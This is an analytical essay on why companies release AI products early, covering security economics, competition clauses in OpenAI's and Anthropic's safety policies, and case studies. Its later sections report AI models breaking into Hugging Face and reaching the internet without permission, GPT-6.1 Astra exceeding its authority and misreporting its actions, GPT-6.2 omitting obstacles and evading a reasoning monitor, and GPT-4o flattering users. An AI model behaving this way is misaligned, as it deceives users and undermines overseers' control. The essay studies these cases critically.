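Even if the company rewarded both teams perfectly, it might still release the email assistant before fixing it, because the company bears the cost of a late launch, while much of the damage from an attack may fall on other people. Commercial pressure here means the expected cost to the company of releasing later.

Say that a redesign would stop strangers' emails from making the assistant send out files, and that it would take a quarter. The company expects 2,000 business customers, each paying $2,000 a quarter, so waiting loses $4 million in sales. Meanwhile, 500 of those customers sign up with a rival and stay there for another six quarters, which loses the company a further $6 million. The commercial pressure is therefore $10 million. (All the figures for the assistant are invented, and they leave out the cost of running it.)

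If the 500 customers came back after only one more quarter, the further loss would be $1 million and the pressure would be $5 million. Much of the pressure to launch early therefore depends on how long customers stay with the product they choose first.

### Why being first can be worth so much

In the 2001 paper that introduced Paddy and Brian, Anderson explains why early entry matters so much in software. His argument has five steps:

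1. Many products become more useful to each customer as more people use them. A telephone is the standard example, but people also bought PCs because developers wrote more programs for them.
2. The first copy of a program may cost millions to make, while later copies cost almost nothing. If companies competed only on price, the price would fall towards zero, so they need another way to keep customers.
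3. Switching to another product is often expensive, so customers stay even when a cheaper one exists.
4. These markets therefore tend to end up with one dominant company, and getting in early is extremely valuable.
5. Security takes time and can make a product harder for outside developers to work with, so a company trying to win the market has reason to postpone it.

Anderson calls the resulting approach the "Microsoft philosophy" of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He considers it perfectly rational in many markets of this kind, though he notes that cynics blamed it on Bill Gates's character.

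Switching costs also give a rough estimate of what an early lead is worth. Anderson cites a result from economic theory that a company's customer base should be worth the total amount its customers would have to spend to move to a competitor. If moving would cost each of 2,000 customers $3,000, the base is worth $6 million, because the company could charge each customer up to $3,000 more before leaving became worthwhile.

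The need to attract outside developers explains some security decisions. Windows NT had access controls, which limit what each program may do, but most applications ran with administrator privileges and so avoided them. Anderson argues that compulsory controls would have made Windows less valuable to the developers Microsoft needed. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore write that once such a company has captured its market, it may add too much security in order to lock customers in. A company that tightens security late may be protecting its sales as well as its users.

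### Do these conditions hold for AI assistants?

Anderson's examples are operating systems, phones and payment cards, so applying his argument to AI assistants is a matter of judgement.

The benefit of having many other users looks weaker. The email assistant can answer a customer just as well if no other company uses it, whereas a telephone is useless if nobody else has one. Popularity could still help, because developers may connect their tools to the most popular assistants first. An open standard such as MCP reduces that advantage by letting a developer write one connector for several assistants.

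An AI company's costs only partly resemble those of a company that sells copies of a program. Training a model is expensive, as is writing a program, but every reply also uses computing power, so the AI company pays more to serve each additional customer.

Switching costs probably vary most. After a safeguard blocked one engineer, he switched from Claude Code to GLM 5.3 in the middle of a job. A company that has connected an assistant to its mail, files and customer records would have to set up those connections again, retrain staff and perhaps wait for a contract to end. It would also have to repeat its security checks, so buyers who check carefully may find it harder to switch.

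Anderson's argument is therefore probably stronger for assistants built into a company's systems than for chatbots that people open in a browser. When switching is easy, customers can leave a company that launches late, but they can also come back when it does launch, and they can leave a company whose product has just leaked their files.

### Who pays when an attack succeeds

Suppose releasing the assistant now would cause $25 million of expected harm, such as a 10% chance of a $250 million loss, and the redesign would prevent all of it. The company would bear 20% of the harm through refunds, legal claims and repairs. Its customers and the people whose details are in their files would bear the rest.

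| Decision | Cost to the company | Cost to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $5 million | $20 million | $25 million |
| Wait a quarter | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |

Releasing now saves the company $5 million but costs other people $20 million, so waiting would be $15 million cheaper overall. A cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker is called an externality.

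Let *H* be the expected harm that waiting would prevent, *s* the share of it that the company bears, and *D* the commercial pressure. The company gains by waiting if

*s* × *H* > *D*

With *H* at $25 million and *D* at $10 million, the company waits only if it bears more than 40% of the harm. If customers returned from the rival sooner and *D* fell to $5 million, the threshold would fall to 20%. The company already bears that share, so waiting and releasing would cost it the same.

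The threshold also depends on how much harm the redesign prevents. If it prevented only $15 million of the harm, waiting would still be cheaper overall, but the company would wait only if it bore more than two-thirds of the harm.

The total for waiting is a little misleading, because the $6 million the company loses goes to the rival. But the table leaves out what customers lose by not having the assistant for three months. That could be more than $6 million, and it matters when judging how early a company ought to release.

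Anderson's best-known evidence that it matters who pays for security failures comes from banks. When a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

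Anderson and Moore attribute the British result to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. Bank staff knew nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, so they became lazy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of liability, since the countries' banks may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that a large security budget can't make up for ignoring the people who report losses.

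People who buy software can also ignore harm to others. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that someone might happily spend $100 to protect their own computer from attack, but hardly $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack Amazon or Microsoft. A customer of the email assistant might pay to protect its own price list but not to stop a hijacked assistant from sending fraudulent emails to strangers. The company would then have little commercial reason to prevent those emails unless somebody made it pay for them.

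### Why buyers may not pay for better protection

A company could charge more for a safer assistant, but only if buyers could tell it was safer. Anderson illustrates the difficulty with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. Half the cars are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers might first offer the average of $2,000. Nobody with a good car would sell at that price, so only bad cars would be on sale, and the price would fall to $1,000.

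Anderson and Moore argue that buyers have no reason to trust vendors' claims about security, and that vendors themselves often don't know how secure their software is. If a safer assistant costs more to build and buyers won't pay more for it, the company that builds it loses money to a less careful competitor.

Buyers of AI models could use some public information, such as Gray Swan's attack success rates, to rule out the weakest models. But the buyer of an email assistant can't learn from a test of the model alone how safely the company has connected that model to tools.

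Independent certificates could help, though their value depends on who pays for them. Under the American government's older scheme, the Orange Book, the government evaluated products that it planned to rely on. A later European scheme had the vendor pay the evaluator, and the international Common Criteria scheme kept this arrangement. Anderson argues that it encouraged vendors to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases, and none convinced him that Common Criteria worked.

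The person choosing a product may also have different interests from the people who will use it. According to Anderson, managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from well-known companies, because they are then less likely to lose their jobs if something goes wrong. A little-known company selling a safer assistant would have to overcome that fear as well as the assistant's higher price.

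Public disclosure gives companies another reason to fix flaws. Anderson and Moore cite a quantitative study in which vendors fixed flaws faster after disclosure. Attacks increased, but reported vulnerabilities declined over time. Disclosure may therefore have made software safer in the long run while exposing some users in the meantime.

### Selling first and patching later

Releasing early looks more reasonable if the company can repair the product cheaply afterwards. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003; later version published in 2006) presents an economic model in which a vendor decides when to release a product with bugs and how much to invest in fixing it later. Once the vendor has developed a repair, or patch, it can send it to every customer at almost no further cost.

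A simplified calculation, which isn't theirs, shows why the number of customers matters. Let *n* be the number of customers and *g* what the vendor gains from each by releasing early. Developing a patch costs *F*, however many people use it. The vendor's gain from releasing early is

*n* × *g* − *F*

Suppose the vendor gains $2 per customer and the patch costs $1 million. With 100,000 customers, it loses $800,000 by releasing early. With 10 million customers, it gains $19 million. A company that makes kettles has to repair each faulty one separately, at a cost of *c*, so its gain is

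*n* × (*g* − *c*)

If each repair costs a kettle maker $5, it loses $3 per kettle whether it sells a thousand or a million. Arora and colleagues similarly find that a larger market encourages a software vendor to release earlier with more bugs, but that market size does not affect the quality of physical goods.

They also find that higher spending on patches accompanies earlier release. A company that is better at fixing its software can release it sooner. By this reasoning, a company that builds an excellent repair team may then launch products with more flaws.

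In the 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a software company without competitors releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. One likely reason is that the company can collect in its price only part of what customers gain from an earlier release, so it has less reason to hurry.

Counting the time customers lose by waiting could change the right decision about the email assistant. Suppose waiting a quarter costs customers $20 million in time they would have saved, and costs the company $10 million. Waiting then costs $30 million in total and prevents $25 million of harm, so releasing now is better overall. If customers would lose less than $15 million, waiting is better. A security team that counts only the harm from attacks could recommend a delay that customers would reasonably object to.

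In the 2003 version of their paper, Arora and colleagues model two competing companies and find that the one offering customers more value always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers can use it sooner and get better support afterwards. The monopolist releases too late, so an earlier date might be closer to the best one, or it might be too early.

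The model's result on timing is less reassuring when the people harmed aren't customers. Customers who expect bugs may pay less for the product, which gives the company a reason to fix them, but a stranger whose address leaks from someone else's inbox can't influence the price this way.

### What if the patch doesn't work?

Most companies run AI assistants on their own servers, so they can change an assistant for everyone at once. This makes some repairs even easier than in the original model. When customers run the software themselves, they have to install each patch, and many don't. In 2017, the WannaCry attack hit more than 200,000 computers two months after Microsoft had released a patch.

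*Patching the Cloud* extends the earlier research to software run by the vendor. Such a vendor bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run the software, but in the paper's model it does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller proportion of them. This doesn't contradict the 40% calculation, which changes only the company's share of the harm, because the two vendors in *Patching the Cloud* run different kinds of business. But it does suggest that a company won't necessarily delay a release just because it pays for more of the defects.

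Prompt injection may not be cheap to patch after release, because a patch that blocks one route for stealing files may leave others open. Suppose the $25 million of harm would occur evenly over the quarter, and the company can release a patch after one month. If the patch stops all further attacks, the harm falls to about $8.3 million, which is less than the $10 million cost of waiting. Releasing first would then be cheaper overall, leaving aside what customers lose through delay. If the patch stops only half the later harm, the total is about $16.7 million, and waiting would be cheaper.

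Some protections also have to run every time someone uses the product. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The CaMeL design also uses extra tokens each time it runs. This overhead grows with the number of users, so spreading it across 10 million customers doesn't make it negligible for each one.

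Repairs can also become harder after launch. Before release, the company can limit the assistant to drafting replies to outsiders without removing a feature anyone uses. A year later, customers may depend on automatic replies in their daily work, and removing them would bring complaints and cancelled contracts. A later patch also can't undo a leak if a competitor has already read a price list.

Competition may also affect how quickly companies fix flaws. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied flaws that several vendors shared and found evidence that patching times depended on whether direct competitors or companies in other markets had the same flaw. The study measured how long vendors took to fix flaws after release, so it can't show whether competition made the products safer when they first went on sale.

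### How competition gets into written safety rules

Competition can make a company release early even when it would prefer that everyone waited. Suppose the rival in the email example has the same number of customers, the same weakness and the same choice. If both companies wait, each loses only the quarter's $4 million in sales, because customers have nowhere else to go. If both release, each pays $5 million for its share of the harm.

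If only one company releases, it wins 500 of the other's customers for seven quarters, worth $7 million. Its share of the harm rises to $6.25 million because it has 25% more customers. Overall, it gains $0.75 million. The table shows the result for one of the companies.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | Loses $4 million | Loses $10 million |
| Company releases | Gains $0.75 million | Loses $5 million |

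Whatever the rival does, the company is better off releasing, and the rival faces the same figures. So both release and lose $5 million each, although each would have lost only $4 million if both had waited. Economists call this a collective action problem. The two largest developers of AI models have changed their safety rules to account for less careful competitors. Those rules cover severe or catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so they wouldn't apply to a leaked price list, but the commercial reasoning is similar.

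OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards they need. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, April 2025) said that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that sentence, which sounds like it allows OpenAI to copy the least careful company.

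The full clause is narrower. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a competitor has released such a system. It can then change only the safeguards for that kind of capability, and only under these conditions:

- it judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and shares information to support that claim.

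OpenAI's stated reason is that a competitor's unsafe release could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would do less to reduce it. The last condition is meant to prevent a "race to the bottom on safety". It would do little by itself, since a company can easily stay slightly safer than a competitor with almost no safeguards. The judgement about overall risk matters more, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

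Competitors also affect OpenAI's ordinary release decisions under the framework. When an internal group of safety leaders assesses whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models, among other things. The group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI has to announce when it uses the clause, but not when the group considers this risk.

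The clause appears to still be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote in a separate document on its legal duties that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but in September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used it to classify a new model and linked to the April 2025 announcement.

Anthropic's change was larger. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026.

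Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly and were more interested in competitiveness. One company might also be unable to provide some of the strongest protections alone. Semafor quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

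The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. The policy now ties its commitments to what competitors are doing. It defines a "highly capable" model as roughly one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress.

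| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protections at least match theirs |
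| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no commitment to delay when a competitor is close behind and has weak protections, which is when commercial pressure is likely to be greatest. The commitment in the middle row also requires strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model, so a single careless one is enough to stop it from applying.

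Anthropic can still pause in other situations, and writes that it would strongly consider doing so. If the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic must then also use the report to compare its protections with its competitors' and to describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

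The argument about careless competitors is sometimes right, but it depends on how many customers would move. In the email example, a quarter of the customers go to a rival with the same weakness, so about $6.25 million of the $25 million in harm would happen anyway, and waiting would prevent the other $18.75 million. If more than half the customers moved to a rival whose assistant was twice as dangerous, waiting would increase the harm. A company that uses this argument should estimate how many customers would leave and how much more dangerous the alternative is.

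Competition can also raise standards. Anthropic claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own in 2023, and that trying to comply with its policy led Anthropic to build better filters for dangerous content. The claim about influence is Anthropic's assessment of itself, but the dates are consistent with it.

OpenAI has described a similar disadvantage to acting alone. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and described the pause as a competitive disadvantage. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company wants international standards partly to solve collective action problems. In the two-company example, a rule that made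 both companies wait would save each of them $1 million. A large developer could also benefit from a standard that smaller competitors found harder to meet, so its support doesn't prove that the standard is good.

### When the market rewards waiting

Anderson's account of buyers who can't judge security fits consumers better than business customers. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, a survey of security leaders and executives, 64% of respondents had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them, up from 37% a year earlier. If a buyer with such a process rejects the email assistant, releasing it early won't win that customer.

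Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 expected customers would refuse to buy until the redesign was complete. Waiting would then lose sales only to the other 800, or $1.6 million in the first quarter instead of $4 million. If the same proportion of those 800 went to the rival for six more quarters, the company would lose another $2.4 million. The total sales lost by waiting would fall from $10 million to $4 million. The company's share of the harm would also fall, from $5 million to $2 million, because fewer customers would be using the unsafe version. Since $4 million is still more than $2 million, the company would still release early to the 800 customers who didn't check, so careful buyers don't necessarily protect anyone else.

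The survey also doesn't show how strict the assessments are. An organisation's process may be just a short questionnaire, and the organisation may buy the product whatever the answers are. Data on how often buyers reject a product, or pay more for a safer one, would be more useful.

An attack can also cost the company more than its share of the direct harm. Suppose the company expects to lose $6 million in future sales if it releases now, because some customers would leave after an attack. With its $5 million share of the harm, releasing now would cost it $11 million, so it would wait without anyone requiring it to. But it loses those sales only if customers hear about the attack, blame the right company and are able to leave. The high switching costs that make early release attractive also make it harder for customers to leave after an attack.

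Insurers could make carelessness more expensive by charging riskier companies higher premiums, but Anderson and Moore explain that this is difficult because when many businesses use the same software, one flaw can lead to claims from all of them at once. They doubted that even Microsoft could have bought insurance if the law had made it responsible for its customers' losses. Insurers would face the same problem with an AI model that many companies have connected to their email.

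The company may also have a cheaper option than waiting for the full redesign. Suppose it releases now but requires a person to send any reply the assistant drafts to outsiders. This restriction loses $2 million in sales and prevents $20 million of the harm. The company bears only 20% of the harm, so its share of the prevented harm is $4 million, which still exceeds the lost sales. The total cost is $7 million ($2 million in lost sales and $5 million in remaining harm), compared with $10 million for waiting and $25 million for releasing everything now.

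## Which risks were dealt with before release

The calculations for the email assistant suggest that a company will fix a weakness before release if it expects to bear enough of the harm, and will leave it if delay costs more. Companies seldom publish such figures, but enough is public about a few real decisions to examine who knew what, what a delay would have cost, who decided, and what the company fixed and when.

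### Recall

On 20 May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for a new class of Windows computers called Copilot+ PCs. Recall took a picture of the screen every few seconds and stored the text on the computer so users could search for anything they had seen. Microsoft planned to release it with the first of these computers on 18 June.

Outsiders found a serious weakness within two weeks. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who had worked at Microsoft, got an early copy running and reported that Recall kept the text in an ordinary database, readable whenever the user was logged in. Malicious software running in the user's account could copy everything the user had recently read or typed. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, then published TotalRecall, a free program that copied this data.

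Microsoft had pointed out that Windows encrypted the disk, which would have protected a stolen laptop that was switched off. Beaumont was thinking of an attacker who gets in while the laptop is running. As with the email assistant, the two sides assumed different threat models.

Outsiders don't know whether Microsoft's security engineers objected to the design or never examined it closely. The company's process called for a final security review of new features, and on 3 May its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Microsoft still announced the original design 17 days later.

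Microsoft responded quickly once the criticism was public. On 7 June, it said that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on, that the database would be encrypted, and that users would have to prove their identity before searching it. On 13 June, it removed Recall from the launch. In September, it described a new design that handled the data in a protected part of the computer and let users uninstall the feature. Microsoft's own penetration testers and an outside firm had tested this design for months. Microsoft made Recall generally available on 25 April 2025, ten months late.

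The delay probably hurt Microsoft less than the announcement suggested. The computers went on sale on 18 June without Recall, so Microsoft and the manufacturers lost a selling point but still had a product to sell. Releasing Recall on time had become riskier for Microsoft, because if thieves had used a published tool to steal the contents of people's databases, Microsoft would clearly have been blamed. In the earlier formula, publicity raised *s*, the share of the harm that Microsoft would bear.

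The redesign mainly protected the person who owned the computer. In December 2024, the magazine Tom's Hardware found that a filter meant to keep card numbers out of Recall missed some of them. The messaging service Signal raised a problem the filter couldn't solve. If one person in a conversation uses Recall, it can save messages from others who never agreed to that and don't decide whether Recall is turned on. In May 2025, Signal began blocking such screen captures by default in its Windows application.

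### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. No attack was involved. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI's unusually frank account of the release decision, explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked helpful when OpenAI tested it alone. The combined version did well on the company's standard tests and in A/B tests, in which some users get a new version while others keep the old one.

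Some expert testers who had tried OpenAI's updated model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy internally, but none of its release tests measured it. The company released the update because its test results were good, despite the impressions of a few testers. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April, having seen the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

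In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times added, based on interviews with employees, that users who had the new version were more likely to come back the next day. They also reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user.

A larger A/B test might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. Someone who hears that their bad business plan is brilliant may well click thumbs-up, and the test won't record the loss if the plan later fails. User approval was another misaligned measure of the kind Holmström describes.

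A tester's hunch can be useful if the company knows how often such hunches are right. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault, and testers object on a hunch to 90% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would object to 45 of the 50 faulty ones and 285 of the 950 sound ones, so an update they objected to would have about a 14% chance of a serious fault. If a week's investigation would reliably find the fault, the delay is worthwhile when the fault would do more than about seven times as much harm as the delay.

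These percentages are invented, and OpenAI may have had no record to estimate them from. But waiting a week would probably have done OpenAI little harm, because the previous version of GPT-4o was already running and users could have kept using it. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. It added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a launch over testers' concerns even when the A/B results looked good.

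### Warnings from OpenAI's staff

The next warning concerned how OpenAI tested its models. In *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 29 September 2026), Frenkel, Volz and Freedman describe emails that two employees had sent to top executives months earlier. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models while OpenAI tested their capabilities.

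According to the article as carried by DT Next, an Indian newspaper, executives replied to the employees that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The two employees say the company added no security measures as a result. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

The employees' warning came before the break-in, but that doesn't prove that better monitoring would have prevented it. Monitoring helps only if somebody sees the alarm in time and can stop the test. A later review at OpenAI supports the employees' case more directly. It found other occasions when models had reached the internet without permission and nobody had noticed, which is the kind of gap the employees had complained about.

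They also said that over several months they and their colleagues had asked about weaknesses in the type of software OpenAI used for day-to-day safety management, and that the company dismissed these questions or acted on them too slowly. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing.

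The reporters saw the messages, which is better evidence than recollection. But readers can't see the whole exchange, and the employees spoke anonymously. The article also discloses that the newspaper is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, a claim OpenAI denies.

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some employees had raised security concerns with leaders and the board before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to a report of 3 November 2026 that NDTV republished. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with companies such as Google and Anthropic.

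One concern was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared store, where anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The store's size and complexity may once have deterred spies, who would have had to understand it before finding anything useful. An AI agent can now do much of that searching, so a risk that looked tolerable in 2022 may have grown even if OpenAI changed nothing.

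Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to isolate a program from everything else. Employees often changed the internal tools to suit their work, and no one consistently checked whether the changes made the sandboxes easier to break into.

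OpenAI disputes part of this account. It says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared store doesn't contain the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It also says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Another spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that OpenAI is one of the world's most targeted organisations and so invests heavily in security. A hacker got details about GPT-4 in 2023, but OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company.

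Reuters published the story after federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to the court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He has not been convicted. If the allegation is true, it supports the employees' concern about how easily staff could find information outside their work.

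### Ignored, or weighed and rejected

According to the New York Times headline, OpenAI ignored its employees. A company can also consider a warning carefully and decide not to act on it, which may be a different failure or not a failure at all.

A warning gets a fair hearing when someone with the power to act on it asks how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and what it would take to prevent it. One way to check is to ask whether the executives would have answered differently if the employees had described a danger ten times as great. If so, they were weighing the danger against the delay. They weren't considering the danger if they would have sent the same reply about the release date.

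OpenAI considered the testers' concern about GPT-4o and rejected it, though it could have given the testers more weight. By its own account, it asked whether their impressions should outweigh the good results, and it gave a reason for deciding they should not.

The emails about monitoring are harder to classify. The executives read them and replied, so they didn't ignore them outright. But in their reported answer, they discussed the schedule and didn't estimate what could go wrong. They may have considered the danger elsewhere and judged the existing monitoring adequate. They could also have argued that delaying tests of a model's capabilities would delay the discovery of its dangers. An outsider can't rule out either possibility without seeing the rest of the discussion.

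The older concerns in the Reuters report may include both kinds. Restricting access to code slows down researchers who learn from one another's work, and OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open research culture partly to attract staff and encourage new ideas. A leader could knowingly accept some risk of theft in exchange for those benefits. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, describes such a choice in a post that NDTV quotes. By his account, AI leaders understood the warnings but chose speed because, with competition so tense, they "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

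More evidence might change the mind of someone who weighed a warning and rejected it, but it won't help if the warning never reaches anyone who can act on it.

### What happened to outsiders' bug reports

People outside OpenAI had similar complaints about how it received warnings. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had broken into its systems with the help of an Anthropic model. Hacktron said they reached several employees' ChatGPT accounts and some internal systems, including the shared code repository, according to NDTV. One researcher told The New York Times that the attack could have given him full access to employees' Slack messages.

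OpenAI first objected to the researchers' methods. According to DT Next, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote to them that going to such lengths was "pretty sad". Some irritation is understandable, because researchers who enter employees' accounts and internal systems may see private material, and companies usually set limits on such tests. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. The company says it took steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

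In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy risks, reported a different flaw. If an attacker had already compromised a device, the flaw exposed the user's entire ChatGPT history and let the attacker interact invisibly with the user's browser sessions. The report sat in OpenAI's bug bounty programme until Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. They responded, and OpenAI fixed the flaw.

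OpenAI paid $500, which Wardle considered low for such a serious flaw. A company could reasonably give lower priority to an attack that works only on a compromised device, because an intruder there can already do a lot of damage. But a complete record of someone's private conversations is much more valuable to an intruder than the data most applications hold, and Recall had faced the same objection two years earlier.

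Pusateri said OpenAI took immediate action on flaws that independent researchers reported. Wardle's account suggests that it acted only after the right engineers had heard about the flaw. Both could be true if OpenAI measures its response time from when a report reaches the people who can fix the flaw. The delay before that matters just as much to a user whose history is exposed.

These bugs were in systems OpenAI was already running, so the reports can't show what it did before release. They do show that a working demonstration wasn't always enough to get a bug considered quickly. Hacktron demonstrated its attack and still got an annoyed response, and Wardle needed personal contacts to get past the queue.

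### When the release gave way

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, describes two problems in internal tests. The model tended to go beyond the work it was permitted to do without checking back for instructions. It also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and, in some tests, gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

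These problems make each other worse. A user can often undo an unauthorised action, such as deleting the wrong files, if they learn of it soon enough. If the model's report leaves out the deletion, they may not find out until they need the files.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that any decision about safety and alignment involves a trade-off. Rai quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and communicating what it had done. OpenAI gave up a prominent launch, since it had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, and was about to hold its annual developer conference.

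In the meantime, OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, the previous model, which had gone on sale earlier that month. OpenAI had described Astra as better than its predecessor both at handling unsafe requests safely and at not refusing harmless ones. A product team and a security team could both accept that result. GPT-6.1 would have given customers a more capable model but weaker control over it.

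The gap lasted seven weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, a few days before Anthropic was due to list its shares. OpenAI had briefly paused training its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

OpenAI didn't fully resolve the second problem before releasing GPT-6.2. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's blog review of OpenAI's safety documentation, quotes the company's summary of its tests. GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Because the comparison is with GPT-6, GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1, the model that failed and was shelved. Even so, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with a measured weakness closely related to one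 of its reasons for holding back GPT-6.1.

OpenAI also disclosed that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 was better than GPT-6 at evading a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. Users could also talk it out of its restrictions more easily, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses, which thezvi describes as only a partial fix. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring for unauthorised behaviour and tightened containment during training and testing. It therefore appears to have accepted the remaining risk with added protections rather than eliminated it.

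Meta has also delayed a model. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. The example suited his argument because it presented Meta as a company that could restrain itself. His account may be accurate, but an outsider who knows only that Meta had "safety and security concerns" can't tell whether it gave up a valuable launch or postponed a model that wasn't ready anyway.

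### What the fixed risks had in common

Companies seem likely to fix a risk early if it is public, easy to measure, covered by a written threshold or harmful to the company, and to leave it if it is diffuse or uncertain. The table compares the cases on most of these points. It omits Muse because Zuckerberg's description could fit any of the other risks.

| Risk | Who knew before the decision | Had anyone measured or demonstrated it? | Who would bear most of the harm | What the company did |
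|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall's readable database | The public | Yes, with a free program | Users | Postponed and redesigned it |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Some testers | No | Users | Released it, then withdrew it within days |
| Weak monitoring of OpenAI's tests | Some employees and executives | Unclear | Organisations outside OpenAI | Continued testing |
| Wide access to OpenAI's code | Employees, leaders and the board | Partly, through the 2023 hack | OpenAI | Left much of it in place for years, by employees' account |
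| GPT-6.1 exceeding its permission | OpenAI staff | Yes, in internal tests | Users | Shelved the model |
| GPT-6.2 omitting obstacles | OpenAI staff | Yes, in internal tests | Users | Released it and disclosed the weakness |

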